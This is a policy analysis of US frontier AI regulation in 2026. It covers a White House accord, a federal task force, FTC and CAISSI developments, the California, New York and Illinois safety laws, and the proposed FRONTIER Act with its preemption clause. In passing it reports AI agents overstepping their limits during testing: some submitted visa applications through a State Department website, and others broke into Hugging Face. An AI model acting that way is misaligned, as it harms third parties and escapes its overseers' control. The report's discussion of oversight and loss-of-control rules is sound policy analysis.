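The Accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 because it covers biological and chemical threats and its controls apply during training, before a model reaches any trusted partner. Its promise to prevent unintended hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents.

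The accord has no enforcement mechanism, however, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". It does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop, and the reports go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

Those meetings could lead to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already brought such claims against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Competitors who agree to slow down risk looking like a cartel, whereas a statute could require every developer to take the same precautions. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

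### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is also supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

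*Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: attacks on computer systems and essential services, the misuse of biology and other technology that has peaceful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area puts loss of control on the federal agenda, but so far only as a subject of study.

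The Force's most concrete idea, set out in its reported charter, is to examine whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent it from happening again.

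Clayton also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, but current law may not support him. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that an employer is liable for harm its employees cause in the course of its business, but that this rule does not cover the same harm caused by an AI agent. It thinks tort law probably cannot deal with agents that a company uses only internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July. The Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply.

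The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The executive order doesn't give anyone that power, so the investigation may produce information that a company would not volunteer.

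The investigation could also give the Accord some indirect legal force. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception. It might do the same if a company signed the Accord and then ignored it, though it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Force, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors.

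The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it deals with misuse rather than loss of control.

### CAISSI moves towards the White House

CAISI also adopted the new terminology in the autumn and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still evaluates advanced models and has a role in the testing framework, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention it by name. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and NIST, which houses the centre, appears only among the bodies that agencies consult.

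In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, CNA reported, citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

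A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. The events of June partly support this, because the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and then ordered restrictions within two weeks of it. But the White House also negotiates with AI companies and wants them to stay ahead of China. Test results are less credible if the testers answer to officials who may want a popular model released quickly, or who are in a dispute with its developer.

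### What the federal approach covers

| Instrument | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control | Can the government compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Export controls | Yes, in Anthropic's case | Untested | Untested | Yes, within unclear legal limits |
| White House Accord | Yes | Yes | Partly, through promises to monitor models and prevent unintended hacking | No |
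| Super Intelligence Force | Under study | Under study | Under study | No |
| FTC investigation | If a company misled or harmed consumers | If a company misled or harmed consumers | If a company misled or harmed consumers | Yes, to provide information |

Under the order, the government has an established testing process only for cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks if the developer agreed.

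The order also barely covers internal use. A developer can ask for a designation while a model is in development, but the 30-day window depends on a planned release to partners, so it would not apply to a developer that kept the model for its own research. The order would not have required OpenAI to do anything about the agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing.

The federal government asks more of the AI systems it uses itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No federal rule requires developers to meet that standard for the models they run themselves.

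### The case for voluntary cooperation

The administration's main argument is about competition with China. Trump says the United States is ahead and that the winner of this race will benefit enormously, so he will not "stifle" the industry. Executive Order 14409 also argues on security grounds that the government should help deploy the best new models quickly, because they can strengthen defences. A slow licensing system could leave hospitals and banks without a model that would help them repair their software, while foreign attackers used a model of their own.

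Trump also argues that companies understand they "have to self-police", and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Clayton adds that the government needs candid discussions with developers about new risks. Clayton's view is plausible, because developers know far more about their models than officials do and may say less if every disclosure could lead to a penalty.

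Self-policing has had some results. The day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But existing criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm, and it is hard to use against an AI agent that nobody told to commit a crime. The argument that self-policing encourages candour is also weaker since June, when a report from one company led the government to restrict another company's models.

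### Three criticisms

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress without recommending legislation, is concerned that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It adds that the government would collect sensitive details about models and security flaws in its own systems, which might attract attackers. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations have the resources to do the technical work. The Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to require tests before release.

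Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), accepts the voluntary approach but objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, while no expert outside the government can check the results. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies can't currently tell how to qualify for it.

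The Cato Institute thinks the government already has too much discretion. It cites the treatment of Anthropic as evidence that officials will use such power arbitrarily, and warns that a president could shut down a model because of the opinions it expresses. Under its proposal, the government would have to prove to a judge that a model met a clear statutory test for catastrophic risk, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The institute suggests a test like the one in Anthropic's recent draft bill, based on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

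Cato's proposal would protect developers better than the current system does, but its legal test would be hard to apply before a release, when there are no deaths to count and a judge would have to decide how likely the model is to contribute to an attack. The judge would need the kind of technical evidence that the Congressional Research Service doubts the government can gather in 30 days. If tests of the model were inconclusive, a strict burden of proof would favour release.

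## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have the only binding American laws written for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Federal measures are either voluntary or based on statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

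Only California's law is in force as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later. Both states copied much of California's text word for word, so a developer that understands California's law understands most of the other two.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the expert group he convened recommended principles for regulating frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a more limited bill, SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. SB 53 did not require developers to be able to switch their models off. It also left out independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation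 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

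### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53, as enacted, applies to "frontier developers" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy database AGORA). These are companies or people that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. Some duties can therefore begin before the model is finished.

The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold.

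The act is less clear about what happens when one company modifies another's model. If the company making the changes has to count the compute from the original training run, even light fine-tuning of a frontier model could make it a frontier developer. The act has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for modifications. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they fall under New York's law, which uses almost the same definition of a frontier developer.

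Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls the start-up, the start-up counts as large.

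The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but the legislature said in its findings that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself.

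### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

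- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the only source is another AI model. It also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

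California's definition of catastrophic risk seems to leave out cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a model's help but direct themselves, because the model is then acting under human oversight. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence covers such attacks, for example when unskilled criminals use a model to attack a power company. California's law does cover a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, so the legislature did not exclude human misuse in general.

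The single-incident requirement could also cause disputes. If an AI agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 1,000.

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish on its website a "frontier AI framework", which is California's version of a company safety framework. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

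1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them
3. applying mitigations based on the test results
4. reviewing the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
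7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight

The act leaves the choice of thresholds, tests and safeguards to the developer. A developer could probably satisfy the fifth item, for example, by explaining that it uses outside evaluators only occasionally.

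The law nonetheless requires the developer to follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to two weeks of outside testing before every release, and then skips the testing to beat a competitor to market, it breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The developer can change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the text does not require it to publish the change before acting on it.

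### The report due with each new model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer can put all this in a "system card" or "model card", a document that companies already often publish with a new model.

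A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to a government laboratory for testing therefore doesn't require a transparency report. Giving it to selected companies so they can secure their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos, probably does, even without a public release. A model used only inside the company doesn't need a report, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of internal use.

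Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

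This rule also covers statements made outside the documents the act requires. If a company's tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its chief executive told a journalist that the model posed no such danger, the remark could break the law. The rule does not require the company to disclose the test result in the interview.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people who know that a company's public account is wrong. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and it can't use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report.

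The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. It does not mention journalists. An engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents is not a covered employee and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

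In court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins, and can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

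Only the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The act does not authorise the state to take a model off the market.

A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a company's $20 billion annual revenue, while EU fines can reach 3%. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would violate the act but face no civil penalty under it.

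The attorney general does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53, although critics have alleged that OpenAI breached it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, so developers had to use contact details on its website in the meantime. In February 2026, Wiener thought it was too early to judge the law.

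Outsiders will still find this hard to judge later, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual reports on incidents and whistleblowing, but these may include only anonymised and combined information.

### How New York weakened its first version

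New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of ...". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

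"Deploying" a model included using it, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating models, so the ban could have applied to some internal use. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. A court could have ordered developers to stop violating the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection has some basis, since the bill did not specify how likely a disaster had to be before the risk became unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and the legislature could have kept the ban and asked the regulator to provide more detail.

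Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 under an agreement with the legislature to amend it. *Davis Wright Tremaine's New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate (2025)* reports that legislators introduced the new text on 6 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53.

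The new text drops the ban on deployment, the power to seek court orders and the requirement to make tests repeatable. It also no longer covers models "distilled" from a frontier model unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for each later one. Penalties for ten violations could total up to $280 million under the old text, $28 million under the new one and $10 million in California.

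Cooley also says the amendment removed an annual audit and a section on whistleblowers, but neither was in the bill that the legislature passed in June. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces them to earlier drafts.

Some changes made the law stronger. It now requires transparency reports and summaries of assessments of internal use, and it lowers the threshold for deaths and serious injuries to more than 50 people. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This wording could help the attorney general in a case against a developer with a vague framework.

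### What New York adds to California's model

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees how financial companies report cyberattacks, will supervise developers. The office can write rules to implement the law and can consider further reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power.

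From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and its major owners, including anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held company. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

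This works more like a register than a licence. The text does not provide for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which includes practically any widely available model. It exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section of its own.

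### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's register and penalties. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not.

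The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. The text gives no later date for transparency reports, so that requirement appears to take effect with the rest of the law in 2027. Large developers must make the risk summaries in these reports machine-readable, which should help researchers compare companies.

Illinois protects more employees than California's special rules do. The Illinois act has a section on covered employees, and it also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore have explicit protection.

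| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
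| Registration of large developers | No | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes, and broader |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

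Law firms disagree about the three laws' combined effect. Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees the beginnings of a national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else. The second view seems more accurate for the main duties, because one framework and one report per model can satisfy all three states. Deadlines, registers and fees will still differ, and New York's rules may diverge further as its new office uses its powers.

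### How this differs from the EU's approach

The EU requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, and under the Code of Practice the provider can proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The states require a developer to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it.

The programming model from the discussion of the Code broke into a small company's simulated network in 14% of attempts. Suppose its developer requires extra safeguards only if it succeeds in more than 60% of attempts. In the EU, the AI Office could argue that this limit does not keep the risk acceptable, and could demand changes after evaluating the model. California's attorney general could ask only whether the developer had published the limit, tested the model as promised and described the results honestly. If it had done all three, the release would be lawful under SB 53.

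The EU has no fixed limit either and lets companies write their own criteria, which narrows the gap with the states. A framework in California can't be empty, because the act defines it as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But the EU authority can challenge the quality of a company's criteria, and no American state authority clearly has that power.

The American public gets more information than the European public, because California requires large developers to publish their whole framework, subject to redactions, while the EU Code requires only summaries, and not in every case. European regulators, however, get more information than American ones. The AI Office receives detailed Model Reports and can demand access to the model itself, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives mostly summaries and incident reports.

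### Is disclosure enough for now?

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments don't yet know which safeguards work, so a law that prescribed specific safeguards could choose the wrong ones or soon be outdated. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company praised the "trust but verify" principle of Newsom's expert group, which SB 53 applies through transparency instead of technical requirements. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on one.

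The legislature hoped that disclosure would also provide evidence for better rules later. It found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough. Requiring them all to publish lets researchers compare companies and makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a promise. It also costs developers much less than having to get approval for every model.

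State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, defended the stricter version after the Senate passed it in June 2025. He compared using powerful AI without basic safeguards to letting a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025). By that analogy, requiring companies to describe their safeguards accurately does not by itself make their AI safer.

Disclosure requirements can also reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated break-ins, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release a model that succeeds in 25%, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The first company therefore has a reason to promise less. The requirement to justify changes publicly makes weakening a promise embarrassing but doesn't forbid it.

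Disclosure works best when the people at risk can act on what they learn. Customers who dislike a chatbot's privacy policy can switch to another chatbot, but people who live near a power station can't protect themselves from an attack on the station by refusing to use the model that carries it out. They depend on legislators to act on the published information. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks, but the act does not impose a general duty of care.

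That makes disclosure easier to defend as a first step than as a permanent system. Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, and Illinois has already adopted them. The supervising offices in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes to the law in annual reports, beginning in 2028 and 2029. California's required review covers only the definitions of who and what the law applies to, so the legislature would have to decide itself whether the duties are strong enough.

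## What would Congress change, and would it override the states?

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would put much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law and let the government stop a dangerous model. As introduced, it would also prevent states from enforcing their own versions, but Trahan is now rewriting that part.

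### How the bill developed

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The 269-page draft also dealt with fraud and the AI workforce, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside organisations to check them.

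In July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate 74-page bill. They gave CAISI's role to a new official, limited the licensed checks to the very largest developers, and left out the draft's whistleblower protections. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

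### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
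| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; register every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Have a licensed verification organisation continuously assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

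The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it covers some companies that the states regulate lightly. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion in three years and earned $60 million is far below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but it would be a large developer under the bill. But a company must meet both conditions, so a research laboratory with almost no customers could spend $15 billion and remain in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, even if it were running a very dangerous model internally.

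The very large developers would face a standard that the state laws lack. The verification organisation would have to judge whether the developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model would easily pass if its benefits were worth $5 billion. Many people would still object to the risk, particularly since the benefits go mostly to the developer and its customers. The bill doesn't expressly forbid a developer from releasing a model that fails this test.

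The FRONTIER Act is weaker than California's SB 53 on two points. It does not protect whistleblowers, and its ban on false statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in its report on a new model. SB 53's ban could also cover a chief executive who misled a journalist about a model's dangers.

### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. This official would receive incident reports, keep the register of large developers and license the verification organisations.

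The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would review them every year. This could remedy an important weakness of the state laws, because the Under Secretary might be able to prohibit a limit as lax as the 60% break-in rate in the earlier example, which California's attorney general could not challenge. But an official who preferred light regulation could set requirements that almost any document would meet.

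The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This is odd because the bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. A future administration that wanted to cover smaller but equally dangerous models would need Congress to amend the law.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to development and internal use as well as release, whereas the EU's power to withdraw a model concerns only the market. It would also normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

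The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary served such an order on 1 March 2027, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April, and could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, until 9 July. Every final order and renewal requires a written finding. Without a final order, the suspension would end by 15 April.

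In this example, the model could be offline for 40 days before the developer could challenge the order in court, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. That is a long time for a company whose business depends on one model. But requiring a court hearing before every suspension could be too slow if an agent were already attacking a power grid.

The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is likely to cause disputes. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon two years from now arguably creates a present risk, even though the disaster isn't imminent. On that reading the Secretary could act early, but a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm is near.

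Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. The government could still restrict a model on other grounds, for example if it would help foreign spies but not threaten a catastrophe.

A developer that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a large developer whose audit was 30 days late could owe $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue for these penalties, so the states would keep a role in enforcement even if they lost their own rules.

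### Attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption can set a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which also overrides stricter ones. Before the FRONTIER Act, the administration and its allies in Congress sought something close to a ceiling for AI in general, but little of what they sought became law.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money from a federal broadband programme.

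An executive order cannot itself override a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC thought the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The administration therefore got a weaker law without establishing that it could demand one. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

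The White House has also pressured states before they legislate. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

On 20 March the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

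The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have restricted state laws for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed this, warning that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that unless Congress changed the draft, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

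### What section 9(b) would remove

The July bill is narrower in subject. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on fraud. But the bill drops the three-year limit and has no other expiry date.

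The sponsors intended the clause to cover existing state laws, though the word "new" might suggest otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. The clause would override the main duties in all three, but California's whistleblower rules would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

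The clause has some awkward effects:

- **Smaller models.** Section 9(b) protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a developer distilled a dangerous model that stayed below that threshold, neither the states nor the bill would require the developer to report on its catastrophic risks.
- **Timing.** Developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, but the clause has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rules from that day, and the federal ones would not apply until March 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute has asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements are ready.
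- **Shutdown powers.** On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations for stricter Californian rules, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes. They include mandatory independent testing, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Section 9(b) would block the testing requirement. A shutdown power is neither transparency, auditing nor incident reporting, so it might survive, although a company could argue that it conflicted with the federal procedure for emergency orders.

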